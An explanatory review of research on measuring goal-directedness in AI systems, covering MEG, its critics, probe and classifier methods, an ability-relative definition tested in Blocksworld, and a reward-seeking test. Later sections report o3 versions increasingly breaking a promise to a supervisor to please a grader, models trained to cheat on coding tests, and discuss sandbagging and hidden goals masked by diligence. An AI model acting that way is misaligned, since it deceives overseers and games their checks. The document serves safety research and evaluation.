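A safety tester who suspects that a recommender is trying to change its users' preferences may not know in which direction. For such cases, MacDermott and colleagues consider a class of utility functions and take the highest score among them. The tester can also name some target variables, and the class then contains every utility function of those variables. If the target is whether the mouse gets the cheese, there are effectively only three: one that is higher when the mouse gets the cheese, one that is higher when it doesn't, and one that is the same either way.

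For systems that follow instructions, the score depends heavily on the choice of target. Suppose a robot fetches whichever drink its user names, tea or coffee, and users name each equally often. If the target is the drink alone, the robot scores 0, because no fixed preference between tea and coffee predicts what it will bring. If the target also includes the user's instruction, the robot scores 0.69.

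One theorem concerns intermediate goals. Suppose a mouse can press a lever that opens a door, and the lever affects the mouse's chance of getting cheese only by opening the door. The mouse must then score at least as high for the door as for the cheese. Any value placed on the cheese also gives the open door a value, the average value of what follows, so a goal about the door can predict any behavior that a goal about the cheese can. MacDermott and colleagues conclude that an agent with a goal for next week must also appear to have one for tomorrow, so testers don't need to watch it for a week. But a high score for tomorrow doesn't show whether the system cares about next week, and far-sightedness was the property that mattered most to writers on AI risk.

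### The CliffWorld experiments

MacDermott and colleagues tested both versions of the measure in CliffWorld, a 4-by-10 grid. The agent starts in the top left corner and tries to reach the top right, but the squares between them are a cliff. Wind pushes the agent an extra square upwards 30 per cent of the time. It receives 10 points on the goal square, −10 on a cliff square and −1 anywhere else. For the version with an unknown goal, a small neural network represented the possible utility functions.

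In one experiment they made the task easier by enlarging the goal to two, three or four squares along each edge, and measured the best policy for each size.

| Length of the goal region | MEG for the actual reward | MEG for the best goal found |
|---|---|---|
| 1 square | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 squares | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 squares | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 squares | 18.9 | 35.4 |

MEG for the actual reward roughly halved as the goal grew, because a larger goal is easier to reach. More policies do well at an easy task, so success is weaker evidence that a policy is trying to reach the goal. This score rose a little at the last step, which the paper does not discuss. The other score stayed high because the best policies always headed for the nearest goal squares, so a goal that included only those squares predicted their behavior better than the actual reward did.

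With a single goal square, the best goal found scored slightly less than the actual reward, so the search had missed a better goal. MacDermott and colleagues warn that a search through a neural network's possible utility functions can get stuck, and that their algorithm guarantees only a lower bound on the true score.

The other experiment used policies that acted at random for a fixed share of the time. At 10 per cent, MEG was 2.4 for the actual reward and 26.1 for the best goal found. At 50 per cent the scores were 0.20 and 2.9, and at 90 per cent both were below 0.1. MEG fell as the policies became more random, as the researchers wanted, but the size of the first drop, from 37.8 for the best policy to 2.4, deserves more attention than they give it.

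### Which variables, and in which surroundings

MacDermott and colleagues list several limits of MEG, the most serious being that the score depends heavily on which variables it is measured for. A mouse that always goes right scores 0 for wanting cheese, because it finds the cheese half the time, but 0.69 for wanting to go right. If utility functions may depend on both what a system observes and what it does, every deterministic policy gets the maximum score, just as Shah's twitching robot maximises a reward for twitching. The modeller can avoid this only by leaving the system's own actions out of the target variables, which is why MacDermott and colleagues say it would be uninformative to measure a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it writes.

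The opposite mistake is to leave out the variable the system's goal depends on, which makes the score misleadingly low. The score also depends on the level of detail. Suppose a mouse can go in four directions, only one of which leads to the cheese, and it always picks the correct one. It scores log 4, or 1.39. If the modeller records only whether the mouse went towards the cheese, the same behaviour scores log 2, or 0.69. MacDermott and colleagues recommend treating MEG as the evidence of goal-directedness that a set of variables provides, and not concluding from a lack of evidence that the system has no goal.

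A MEG score also applies only to the conditions in which it was measured. Two robots might follow the same rules except at the first junction, where one turns into a workshop and the other into an empty corridor in which nothing it does makes any difference. The first could score high while the second scores close to 0.

MEG can also be hard to compute. Recordings alone aren't enough, because testers have to run other policies in the same environment to find out what behavior to expect from a system pursuing the goal. CliffWorld has only 40 squares and the experiments ran on a laptop, but MacDermott and colleagues expect that the computation may be intractable for large problems.

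### Compared with the adaptation test

The paper presents MEG as an improvement on the definition of an agent as a system that adapts its policy. The earlier algorithms require someone to specify which variables are mechanisms, and MacDermott and colleagues show that this choice can change whether the algorithms find an agent. One can model the mouse's situation with or without mechanism variables. The two models describe essentially the same causes and effects, but the algorithms find an agent only in the model with mechanism variables, while MEG gives both models the same score.

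To use MEG, a person still has to pick a possible decision and a possible target, but they can test those choices by trying others and comparing the scores. The earlier method has no way to test whether a variable is really a mechanism. Carey's objection that most of the work is in choosing the variables applies to both methods.

MEG also measures how goal-directed a system is, while the adaptation test gives only a yes or no, and MEG comes with a working program. But it does not check whether a system responds when its surroundings change. MacDermott and colleagues call this its main drawback and suggest also computing MEG under interventions, which they leave to future work.

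### A reader's review and MacDermott's reply

One reader raised this point in an online review of the paper. The adaptation test excludes a rock that happens to be the right size to seal a bottle, but MEG does not. Suppose the rock could have been any of ten sizes, and only its actual size seals the bottle. The goal of sealing the bottle then predicts the rock's size perfectly, while a random guess would be right one time in ten. The rock's MEG is log 10, or about 2.3, which is the highest possible score.

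The third property does not exclude the rock, because the rock's size affects whether the bottle leaks. But the bottle does not affect the rock. The remedy that MacDermott and colleagues suggest would work here. If an experimenter uses bottles with ten different opening sizes equally often, the same rock seals one in ten and its MEG falls to 0. A system that changed its size to fit each bottle would still score 2.3. MacDermott did not discuss the rock in his reply, and the objection stands until somebody develops the version with interventions.

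The reviewer also noticed that a policy is certain to reach the maximum score only if it is the unique best policy or the unique worst. MacDermott agreed but thought the measure should work this way. If two of a mouse's four directions lead to cheese, a mouse that always takes one of them scores 0.69, instead of the 1.39 it would score if only that direction did, because it had a better chance of succeeding by accident. If the utility function gives every outcome the same value, every policy is a best policy, and nobody would want to call them all fully goal-directed.

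The reviewer then asked how MEG scores nearly optimal policies, and whether their scores approach the maximum smoothly. MacDermott recalled, without checking, that MEG increases with a policy's utility if the policy does better than random behaviour and decreases with utility if it does worse. This is correct for Markov decision processes, where MEG depends only on average utility and changes with it at rate β. The rate is positive above chance and negative below it.

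β grows without limit as a policy approaches the unique best one, so the score falls steeply with the first few mistakes. A mouse that errs one time in ten loses almost half its score. In CliffWorld, the policy that acted at random 10 per cent of the time seems to have lost more than 90 per cent of its score, presumably because a random step beside a cliff can lose a lot of reward. Someone who reads a low score as the absence of a goal could therefore miss a system that strongly pursues a goal but occasionally makes mistakes.

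The reviewer was also right to object to the original proof that MEG is never negative. It failed because a prediction can be arbitrarily bad. For example, a model that gives a probability of 0.001 to what actually happens scores −6.9. MacDermott called his proof "nonsense" and replaced it, but kept the claim. The new proof relies on the fact that acting completely at random is always one of the policies in the formula, because no other policy with the same utility is more random. The best prediction therefore can't do worse than a random guess.

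This exchange settled more than most arguments about these definitions because the reviewer objected to specific steps in a calculation. The published paper contains the corrected proof.

### Mice without cheese, stones and black holes

In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Nina Rajcic and Anders Søgaard of the University of Copenhagen conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. They argue mainly from variations on the mouse example, but they also give a parallel case from AI safety, in which a language model on a server may have the goal of stopping anyone from getting administrator access to its weights.

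Rajcic and Søgaard first consider a mouse that wants cheese in a grid that has none. Every strategy is equally good for this mouse, so wandering at random looks the same as pursuing the goal, and they say that the definition would count any agent as goal-directed towards anything beyond its influence. This is true of the one-sentence definition if one reads "optimising" loosely, but the formula gives such a mouse 0. Rajcic and Søgaard acknowledge this in a footnote and reply that 0 is also the highest score available in an empty grid, so all behaviours are equally goal-directed there. This is true in the sense that there is no evidence about any of them. A different problem is that a starving mouse that searches every corner of an empty grid also scores 0, and one would have to put cheese in some of the grids to discover what it wants.

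Next they replace the mouse with a stone that craves cheese but can't move. They accept that the third property may already deal with this case, but that depends on which options the modeller gives the stone. If staying put is its only option, it scores log 1, which is 0. Suppose instead that the modeller lets it go left, go right or stay, and there is cheese on one side. The stone never gets the cheese. The most random policy that never gets the cheese chooses each of the other two options half the time, so it gives the stone's actual behaviour a probability of 1/2, compared with 1/3 for a random guess. The stone therefore scores log 1.5, or 0.41, for avoiding cheese. This is a weakness of MEG, because the formula doesn't check whether a system could actually take the options the modeller lists.

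In the third case a black hole replaces the cheese, and the mouse falls in whichever way it goes. Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that the third property applies, because a modeller could draw an arrow from the mouse's choice to its fate. But the score is 0 with or without that arrow, because both directions lead to the same outcome and so have the same utility. The score can rise above 0 only if the modeller changes the question by adding something the mouse does affect, such as how soon it falls in.

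### How finely to describe a goal

Rajcic and Søgaard have a stronger argument, about how to describe a goal. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese may want that piece, any cheese, only the protein in it, or just something to stop its hunger. It may want to eat the cheese now or claim it for later. They ask how anyone could tell a goal with one set of conditions from a goal with the same conditions plus one more.

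No measure based on behaviour, including MEG, can distinguish two goals that call for the same actions in every observed situation. MEG can distinguish goals that call for different actions, as it did in CliffWorld, where it scored the nearest squares higher than the whole goal region.

MEG has its own difficulty with this, however, because it gives the highest score to the narrowest goal that fits. Suppose a tennis player has four styles of play. One wins by a wide margin, two win narrowly and one loses. A player who always uses the first style scores log(4/3), or 0.29, for wanting to win, and log 4, or 1.39, for wanting to win by a wide margin. Yet the player may care only about winning and use that style because it is the safest. If the modeller keeps adding conditions, the goal eventually becomes a description of exactly what the player did. MacDermott and colleagues mention penalising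 complicated utility functions as an alternative to restricting the variables. Orseau and colleagues' test includes such a penalty, and MEG would probably need one too in any setting with a rich set of possible goals.

### Two mice

In the last case, two mice decide at the same moment, and each can smell the cheese and see what the other decides. Rajcic and Søgaard draw arrows in both directions between the decisions. This creates a loop, which the rules for multiplying probabilities in a causal model do not allow. They conclude that the problem becomes computationally intractable.

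The loop comes partly from how they describe the case. If the mice decide simultaneously, neither can see the other's decision first, so the graph should have no arrows between their decisions. Each mouse's best policy depends on the other's policy, and Hammond and colleagues' mechanism variables represent that dependence without a loop among the events. One can still compute MEG for one mouse by treating the other's policy as a fixed part of its environment.

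But the result can be strange. Suppose the first mouse always goes towards the cheese, and gets it only if a larger rival goes the other way. If the rival goes for the cheese 99.9 per cent of the time, going towards it is still the first mouse's only best policy, and the mouse scores 0.69. If the rival always goes for the cheese, the first mouse can't get it whatever it does, so it scores 0. The first mouse behaves the same way in both cases, and an observer could watch hundreds of runs without noticing that the rival had changed.

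Rajcic and Søgaard's deeper concern is about strategy. A mouse that sees its rival walk away from the cheese has to work out whether the rival is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell, and the answer depends on what the rival expects the mouse to do. Predicting behavior from a goal here requires a theory of how each mouse reasons about the other. Existing methods require strong assumptions, and the computation they need grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. This problem affects any measure that starts by predicting what a system with a given goal would do. It therefore limits MEG where safety researchers would most like to use it, among systems that interact with people and with each other.

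### Is the measure objective?

Rajcic and Søgaard conclude from these cases that a measure of goal-directedness shows only how well a formal model fits a system, not a property of the system itself. MacDermott and colleagues had already said much of this when they described MEG as evidence relative to a set of variables. *The Veto Variable* (2026), an article on why AI agents might resist human override, draws the opposite conclusion from the same fact. It presents such measures as an answer to the worry that goals are only interpretations, because the measures make the interpretation explicit and relative to candidate objectives.

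The disagreement is partly about the word "objective". Two laboratories that agree on the variables, the environment and the possible goals will compute the same MEG. Speed is also relative to a frame of reference, and people still measure it, but physicists can convert a speed from one frame to another. Nobody has a rule for converting a MEG score from one set of variables to another. So Rajcic and Søgaard are right that a bare statement like "this model has a goal-directedness of 12" means very little. Their argument does not show that a score is useless when its assumptions are stated, and they say they are open to using such measures as heuristics in suitable settings.

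They propose instead to watch AI systems interact in realistic simulations and study how behaviour that looks goal-directed arises, without first defining any goals. In support, they cite research on mice whose brain cells track progress through a task, which suggests that an animal can reach a goal without representing the goal itself. They acknowledge a convincing objection to simulations, that people will use these systems differently in the future. An observer of a simulation would also still need a rule for deciding which behaviour counts as persistent or goal-directed, which is the problem MEG is meant to solve.

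### A classifier that reads a network's internal states

MacDermott and colleagues thought that looking inside a network might eventually work better than watching its behaviour, because a goal found there might stay the same in new conditions. Xu and Rivera (2024) tried a version of this in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*. Looking for a measure that was easier to compute, they asked whether a system's policy looks like the kind that comes from pursuing some goal, rather than how well one goal explains the system.

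They compare ways of producing a policy. One can pick a policy at random, or pick a reward function at random and then take a policy that is best, or nearly best, for it. A third way uses a sparse reward function, which gives significant rewards in only a few places and so tends to require planning ahead. The goal-directedness of a policy is the ratio between its probability under a more goal-directed method and its probability under a less goal-directed one:

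G(π) = P(π | best for a random reward) / P(π | picked at random)

For example, suppose a mouse can move between two rooms or stay where it is, and each room has a random reward for being in it. There are four fixed policies: settle in the first room, settle in the second, stay wherever it is, and always switch. If a policy is picked at random, each has a probability of 1/4. One room will almost certainly have a higher reward, and the best policy is to settle there, so each of the two settling policies has a probability of 1/2 of being the best. The settling policies score 2, while staying put and always switching score 0.

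In larger problems nobody can compute these probabilities directly, so Xu and Rivera generate equal numbers of policies by each method and train a classifier to predict which method produced a given policy. If the classifier assigns probability c to the more goal-directed method, the ratio is c/(1 − c). For a mouse that settles in a room, c is 2/3, so the ratio is again 2.

On random tasks with ten states, the classifier relied most on whether a policy got stuck repeating an action that left it in the same state. Policies that reached states with more exits scored higher, which fits an earlier theory that keeping options open helps with most goals. But the classifiers were poor at telling sparse rewards from ordinary ones, and on less structured tasks the best policies were spread so evenly that they were hard to tell from random ones.

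The next experiment used a simulated taxi that picks up and delivers passengers. The classifier learned to distinguish the policies it was trained on, but it was much less clear what it had learned. When Xu and Rivera altered 70 to 80 of a trained taxi's actions so that it got stuck in loops and no longer served any goal, its rating should have dropped but stayed about the same. They reported this failure in an appendix. An earlier forum post on the project, *Measuring coherence and goal directedness in RL policies*, used a somewhat different way of choosing sparse rewards and found that the ratings matched intuition. But the taxis' ratings still began to fall after about 10,000 rounds of training, and the post acknowledges that the classifier may not measure coherence robustly.

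Only the third experiment looked inside a network. Xu and Rivera trained copies of the language model Llama-2-7B on mathematics problems. Some copies learned from every token (a word or part of a word) in each text, and others from a single random token. Xu and Rivera treated learning from a single token as the counterpart of a sparse reward. A classifier trained on the models' activations could also rank models trained on a different set of problems. It rated the models that had learned from one token as the sparsest, followed by those that had learned from ten and then those that had learned from all of them.

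This shows that training leaves a recognisable trace, but it is weak evidence about goals. A model that learned from one word in each text received less feedback, and it is hard to see why that would give it more of a goal. The sparse reward in the definition matters because an agent has to plan how to reach it, and predicting a single word requires no such planning. The experiment would be more convincing if the models that the classifier rated highest also behaved more goal-directedly on another task.

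Rajcic and Søgaard object to the approach in general. Different systems can pursue the same goal through very different internal states, so a classifier trained on some systems may fail on others. A goal may also lie partly outside the system. For example, a mouse may find cheese by looking for something yellow, without representing cheese.

Rajcic and Søgaard tested the first objection by training up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two simple sorting tasks. Classifiers did no better than chance at identifying from a network's weights which task it had learned. This is weaker evidence against Xu and Rivera than it seems, because their language model classifier used activations rather than weights, and activations show what a network does with an input. Rajcic and Søgaard also concede that a different kind of classifier might have succeeded. Anyone could presumably have told the networks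 apart by giving them a few examples to sort, which is an argument for watching behaviour.

### Combining behaviour with internal states

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, study both a model's behaviour and its internal activations. They cite MEG and the criticisms of it but do not compute MEG themselves. They agree that behaviour alone is not enough, partly because a system that fails may lack ability rather than a goal. They asked the language model GPT-OSS-20B to move through grids to a goal square, compared its moves with the best ones, and then trained probes to read its activations.

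The model chose the best move less often in larger grids and in grids with more walls, but rotating or reflecting a grid made no significant difference. When it needed a key to open a door, it succeeded every time. When there was a key but no door, it still picked up the key in 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its mistaken moves were towards the key. A tester who measured only how well the goal square predicted the model's moves would have recorded these moves towards the key as random errors. MacDermott and colleagues described this danger of leaving out a variable.

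The probes recovered a rough map of the grid from the model's activations, including the approximate positions of the model and the goal. Arghal and colleagues found that the model's moves broadly agreed with this map. This helps with a problem that MEG can't address. If a model walks away from the goal because its internal map puts the goal in the wrong place, MEG lowers its score, even though the model is heading for where it believes the goal is. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025), which Everitt co-wrote, deals with the related problem of limited ability by comparing a model's performance with the best its abilities would allow.

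## Goal-directedness redefined as the use a model makes of its abilities

In April 2025, *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* argued that existing definitions of goal-directedness do not distinguish pursuing a goal from being able to reach it. It defined goal-directedness as a model's "propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal". Tom Everitt, a co-author of all three of the group's definitions, wrote the paper with six other researchers, including Jonathan Richens, who had co-written *Discovering Agents*, and Rohin Shah, whose 2018 essays had started the informal debate.

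Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues object that earlier work on AI safety treats goal-directedness as a tendency to achieve a goal, so a system may seem to lack a goal when it only lacks skill. Their criticism covers MEG, Orseau and colleagues' test, Xu and Rivera's classifier, and the definition of an agent as a system that adapts its policy. It fits MEG best, because a better player of the same game usually gets a higher MEG score. It fits the adaptation definition less well, since that depends on whether a system would adapt its policy, not on how well it performs. But a system too weak to notice a change would still not count as an agent.

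### Performance as a share of ability

The new definition compares what a model achieves with what it would achieve if it made full use of its abilities:

goal-directedness = (actual performance − random performance) / (full-ability performance − random performance)

Each term is an average over many attempts. A model scores 1 if it does as well as its abilities allow, even if it does the task badly, and 0 if it does only as well as it would by acting at random. A negative score means it does worse than random, and a score above 1 means the tester has underestimated its abilities.

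Suppose again that cheese is equally likely to be on the left or the right, so a mouse that moves at random finds it half the time. A mouse with a poor nose can tell which side a smell comes from 60 per cent of the time in a separate test. It also finds the cheese 60 per cent of the time, so it scores (0.6 − 0.5) / (0.6 − 0.5) = 1. A mouse with a good nose picks the correct side in the smell test 90 per cent of the time but finds the cheese only 80 per cent of the time. It scores (0.8 − 0.5) / (0.9 − 0.5) = 0.75, which is lower than the first mouse's score, whereas MEG ranks the second mouse higher.

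| Mouse | Correct in the smell test | Gets the cheese | New score | MEG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor nose, full effort | 60 per cent | 60 per cent | 1 | 0.02 |
| Good nose, less effort when looking for cheese | 90 per cent | 80 per cent | 0.75 | 0.19 |
| Good nose, less effort in the smell test too | 80 per cent | 80 per cent | 1 | 0.19 |
| Good nose, no interest in cheese | 90 per cent | 50 per cent | 0 | 0 |

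The mouse that holds back everywhere is scored as fully goal-directed, because the tester mistakes its lack of effort for a poor sense of smell. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues therefore have to assume that a short, separate test requires less goal-directedness than a long task. They say their results support this assumption. The results show that models make less effort in long tasks, but not that they make their full effort in short ones.

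In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard suggest that taking ability into account could in theory handle their example of a stone that craves cheese but cannot move, but the formula does not obviously do this. If choosing at random among left, right and staying put would find the cheese a third of the time, the stone scores (0 − ⅓) / (0 − ⅓) = 1 and counts as fully goal-directed. If the random baseline cannot move either, the score is 0 divided by 0, which is undefined. The definition makes sense only for systems whose abilities let them do better than chance.

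### Building towers from blocks

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues tested language models in Blocksworld, a simulated table with three, four or five blocks that a model moves by typing commands. Each block is 5 to 10 cm high. A model can measure a block any number of times, but each reading has a random error with a standard deviation of 10 per cent of the block's height. For a 10 cm block, one reading is typically off by about 1 cm, and the average of 25 readings by about 0.2 cm. The researchers tell the model in the prompt that repeated measurements help.

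| Task | What the model has to do | Abilities tested separately |
|---|---|---|
| Information Gathering | Measure the blocks and build the tallest tower it can from two of them | Estimating a height |
| Cognitive Effort | Divide blocks of known height between two towers so that the lower one is as high as possible | Listing arrangements, working out their heights, picking the best |
| Plan and Execute | Choose such an arrangement and build it | The same three, and building a given arrangement |
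| Combined | Measure the blocks, then choose an arrangement and build it | All five |

In Plan and Execute, the environment replaced one in five actions with a random one and added an irrelevant Wikipedia passage to one in five of its replies.

A simulation then predicts how well a model would do if it used these abilities fully. For Information Gathering, a program takes the real heights and adds errors drawn from those the model made when its only task was to estimate a height. It then picks the two blocks with the highest estimates. Suppose the blocks are 9, 8 and 7 cm high and the errors are −0.5, 0 and +1.3 cm. The estimates are 8.5, 8 and 8.3 cm, so the program picks the 9 cm and 7 cm blocks and gets a tower of 16 cm, when 17 cm was possible. The program repeats this 10,000 times. If the simulated towers average 16.8 cm, the model's own towers average 16.4 cm and random pairs average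 16 cm, the model scores (16.4 − 16) / (16.8 − 16) = 0.5.

The researchers tested eight models in March and April 2025: three Gemini models from Google DeepMind, three GPT models from OpenAI and two Claude models from Anthropic. Each model did every task and every separate test 30 times for each number of blocks. The analysis left out runs that a model did not finish in a reasonable number of steps, usually about 100, which may make models that wander off the task look more goal-directed than they are. It also left out reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before replying, because they often made up the environment's responses.

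### Too few measurements

Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash were the most goal-directed models. Even these two seemed to perform slightly below their abilities on Information Gathering and the Combined task, although the shortfall was within the margin of error. Several models made full use of their abilities on Cognitive Effort.

The Plan and Execute task best shows how the goal-directedness score differs from performance. No model did this task perfectly, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored very high because they built arrangements as well in the full task as in the separate test. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o built almost perfectly in the separate test but did no better than the other models in the full task, so their scores were lower.

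The most common shortcoming was taking too few measurements. All eight models measured each block fewer times when measuring was the first step of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run of the Combined task, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and went ahead without them. Three of its five readings were above 10 cm, the maximum block height, and it then built a poor arrangement.

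Conversation length was not the main reason for this, even though models often do worse in long conversations. The researchers checked by leading the Gemini models through the separate tests one after another in a single conversation at least as long as the full task. The models generally did better this way than when they had to organise the work themselves, although Gemini 1.5 Flash was a partial exception.

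Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" slightly improved its towers on the Information Gathering task, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made them worse, especially with five blocks. Even with encouragement, it fell well short of what its measured abilities predicted.

The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, which the researchers take as a sign that goal-directedness belongs to the model more than to the task. This order matched how persistently the models rebuilt a tower that kept falling down, except for the three Gemini models among the eight tested. It also matched how many measurements each model took when its only task was to estimate a height, except for Gemini 1.5 Flash.

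The second comparison causes a problem for the definition. If taking few measurements in the height test is a sign of low goal-directedness, then some models did not make a full effort in a test meant to measure their full ability. Their true goal-directedness scores would then be lower than the published ones.

*GDM paper*, a short forum review, judges that the test is already mostly saturated, with Gemini 2.0 and Claude 3.7 above 95 per cent and GPT-4 above 70, so the test could not show whether a later model was more goal-directed than Claude 3.7. The reviewer adds that the method works only for tasks that divide cleanly into parts, where performance on the parts predicts performance on the whole. A commenter asked how it could work for Information Gathering, which has only one subtask. It works because the simulation applies the height test to each block in turn.

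The reviewer doubted that the score captures what scheming requires, but suggested that an unexpectedly low score might reveal sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance on a test. This would work only if the model held back more in the full task than in the separate tests. A model that sandbagged equally in both would score 1, like the mouse that holds back everywhere.

These scores are now mostly of historical interest. Nobody appears to have published a rerun on models from 2026, and one would need harder tasks and a way to include reasoning models.

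### Judging moves by the model's own map

Arghal and colleagues (February 2026) also tried to separate goals from ability. They summarise the 2025 definition but do not compute its ratio. Their behavioural measure is the share of a model's moves that a perfect player might have made, the kind of measure that Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues criticise. They try to correct for ability by checking whether a wrong move would have been right if the model's internal representation of the grid had been accurate.

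The model, GPT-OSS-20B, made 3,000 runs on grids that had 7 to 15 squares along each side and ranged from open floors to mazes. Probes recovered the reconstructed map in the table from the model's activations.

| Density of walls | Moves that were best on the real grid | Moves that were best on the reconstructed map | Wrong moves that the map explains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (open floor) | 100 per cent | 94.6 per cent | None to explain |
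| 0.2 | 94.5 per cent | 89.1 per cent | 88.4 per cent |
| 0.6 | 87.3 per cent | 80.3 per cent | 49.6 per cent |
| 1 (maze) | 66.6 per cent | 65.8 per cent | 37.4 per cent |

Averaged over grid sizes, 57.9 per cent of the wrong moves would have been right on the reconstructed map. Arghal and colleagues conclude that many failures came from a faulty picture of the grid rather than a lack of goal-directedness. This is convincing for grids with few walls but less so for mazes, because if only one direction is best, a map pointing in a random direction would still match a quarter of the wrong moves.

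The model's moves also fit the real grid better than they fit the map, which suggests that the probes miss some of the model's information about the grid. Arghal and colleagues attribute this to blurring in the map, which they had reduced to one position for the model and one for the goal. When they allowed several candidate positions, the map accounted for more moves than the real grid did. But each extra candidate also adds another way for a move to count as right.

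It is also unclear whether the model uses this map to choose its moves. Changing the activations that the probes read, one layer at a time, did not affect its moves. Only changes to all layers at once, at other points in the text, altered its choices. The study offers a promising way to judge a model by its own beliefs, but it has not yet shown that the probes found those beliefs.

### What a model believes its grader wants

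The model in the grid had a known goal because its prompt stated one. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) test for a goal that nobody assigned. In reinforcement learning, an automatic grader scores a model's answers. The model may learn to do what its developers intend or whatever the grader rewards, and the researchers call the second reward-seeking. The two kinds of model look the same as long as the grader rewards what the developers intend.

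The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, measure reward-seeking by changing what a model believes its grader rewards and checking whether its behaviour changes to match. They don't state the grader's preference in the prompt, because a model may disbelieve it or suspect a test. In a shorter account on OpenAI's blog, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, they call experiments that state it there "bound to fail" as a reliable measurement. Instead, they train the model further on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos, that present the preference as fact. The documents never show a model acting on the preference, so the model can't copy the behaviour from them.

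A single invented preference turned out not to be enough. In an early trial, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that EU law favoured a certain coding style. It reasoned that the leadership must support the law, and adopted the style. The researchers therefore set the grader against another party. One copy of a model learns that the grader prefers single quotation marks in code and that users prefer double ones, and another copy learns the reverse:

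gap = rate of single quotes (grader prefers single, users double) − rate of single quotes (grader prefers double, users single)

If the first copy uses single quotes 70 per cent of the time and the second 30 per cent, the gap is 40 points in the grader's favour. A model that ignores both parties or gives them equal weight has a gap of 0.

Højmark and colleagues applied this to four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different stages of a reinforcement learning run without safety training. They used three neutral choices of coding style and 14 coding tests. On average, the grader's advantage over users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU law grew during training, while the gaps among the other three changed much less. The growth was clear on two of the four main tests and mixed on the other two.

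Another experiment tested honesty. To get the access it needs for a coding task, the model must promise a supervisor never to use a certain editing tool, but it can't finish the task without that tool.

| Version of o3 | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewards finishing the task and leadership wants honesty | Broke its promise when it believed the reverse | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40 per cent | 24 per cent | 16 points |
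| Late | 87 per cent | 9 per cent | 78 points |

To check the method, the researchers trained three models: one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified whom each model was trained to please. On the other three tests, the model trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader. The researchers attributed this to weak training and to the original model already leaning that way. They also tested two models that Redwood Research, a safety research organisation, had trained to cheat on coding tests. For one choice of style, training to cheat raised the average gap in the grader's favour from 33 to 86 points in one model and from 2 to 15 in the other.

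A change in ability could again be mistaken for a change in goals here. A later version of o3 might be better at absorbing the documents, so a constant preference for the grader would show up more strongly. The small changes in the other gaps do not rule this out, because a model that gives equal weight to users and leadership would show no gap between them however well it absorbed the documents. Højmark and colleagues examined this explanation and several others separately, and found that none adequately accounted for the growth. They acknowledge that their evidence about training comes from a single run, and that future models may detect planted beliefs.

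### Does the reward-seeking test use the causal definitions?

Højmark and colleagues define reward-seeking in causal terms but cite none of the group's definitions of agency, intention or goal-directedness, so their work falls below the lowest level on the scale of adoption. It still closely resembles the causal definition of an agent. Kenton and colleagues ask whether a system would change its policy if its actions affected its utility differently, while Højmark and colleagues change which actions the model believes will earn a high score and check whether its policy changes.

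Kenton and colleagues' experimenter changes the world and lets the system adapt, whereas Højmark and colleagues change only the model's beliefs and leave the actual grader alone. Their experiment can therefore be run on a finished model, but it depends on the model accepting the false belief. A second difference is that Højmark and colleagues deliberately ignore whether a model values a high score for its own sake or as a means to something else, such as avoiding modification.

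Kenton and colleagues designed terminal arrows to make that second distinction. In their terms, the model values the score for its own sake if its policy still responds to what earns a high score when the score can't affect anything else. An experimenter could try to test this by also leading the model to believe that nobody will use its scores. Nobody appears to have tried this test, which would give the causal definition its first use on a real model.

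### An improvement or a change of subject?

The 2025 definition answers the everyday question of whether a model is really trying better than MEG does. We don't say that a weak chess player lacks the desire to win, and this definition likewise doesn't treat low ability as a lack of goal-directedness. It fits the 2021 review's link between goal-directedness and competence better than any earlier formula. It also helps developers respond to a disappointing result, since a model that lacks ability needs different treatment from one that isn't using the ability it has.

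But the formula takes the goal as given, which leaves out the question that started the debate. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues acknowledge that they measure goal-directedness only towards the goal in the prompt. A low score may mean that a model is pursuing something else. They suggest, for example, that training models to keep their answers short could conflict with stacking blocks precisely. A high score doesn't rule out a hidden goal either, because a model with one might work hard on every assigned task to keep its developers' trust.

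Arghal and colleagues' grids provide a small example of a goal the model was not assigned. When two routes to the goal square were equally short and one passed a key that opened nothing, the model picked up the key in 67.3 per cent of runs. Adding the key changed its scores on the assigned task only a little. The share of its moves that were the best available rose from 74.3 to 76.0 per cent, while the share of runs in which it reached the goal fell from 75.5 to 71.4 per cent. Nobody could have inferred a preference for keys from those scores alone. The researchers suggest that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games.

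For safety, the redefinition changes the subject in Strawson's sense, because it measures something closer to diligence than to having a goal. A developer who reports that a model is "95 per cent goal-directed" in this sense has not identified the model's goals. Højmark and colleagues come closer to the original worry by testing for a goal that developers did not intend, but they could do so only because they already suspected which goal it was. MacDermott and colleagues can search a class of possible goals, although the tester still has to choose the class. None of these methods would find a goal outside those the tester chose to look for.

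## Judging definitions that AI systems propose

Human researchers wrote the definitions compared so far, and other people then spent years finding their flaws. AI systems can now do mathematics much harder than anything in those papers, so researchers will probably soon have to judge definitions that a model has proposed.

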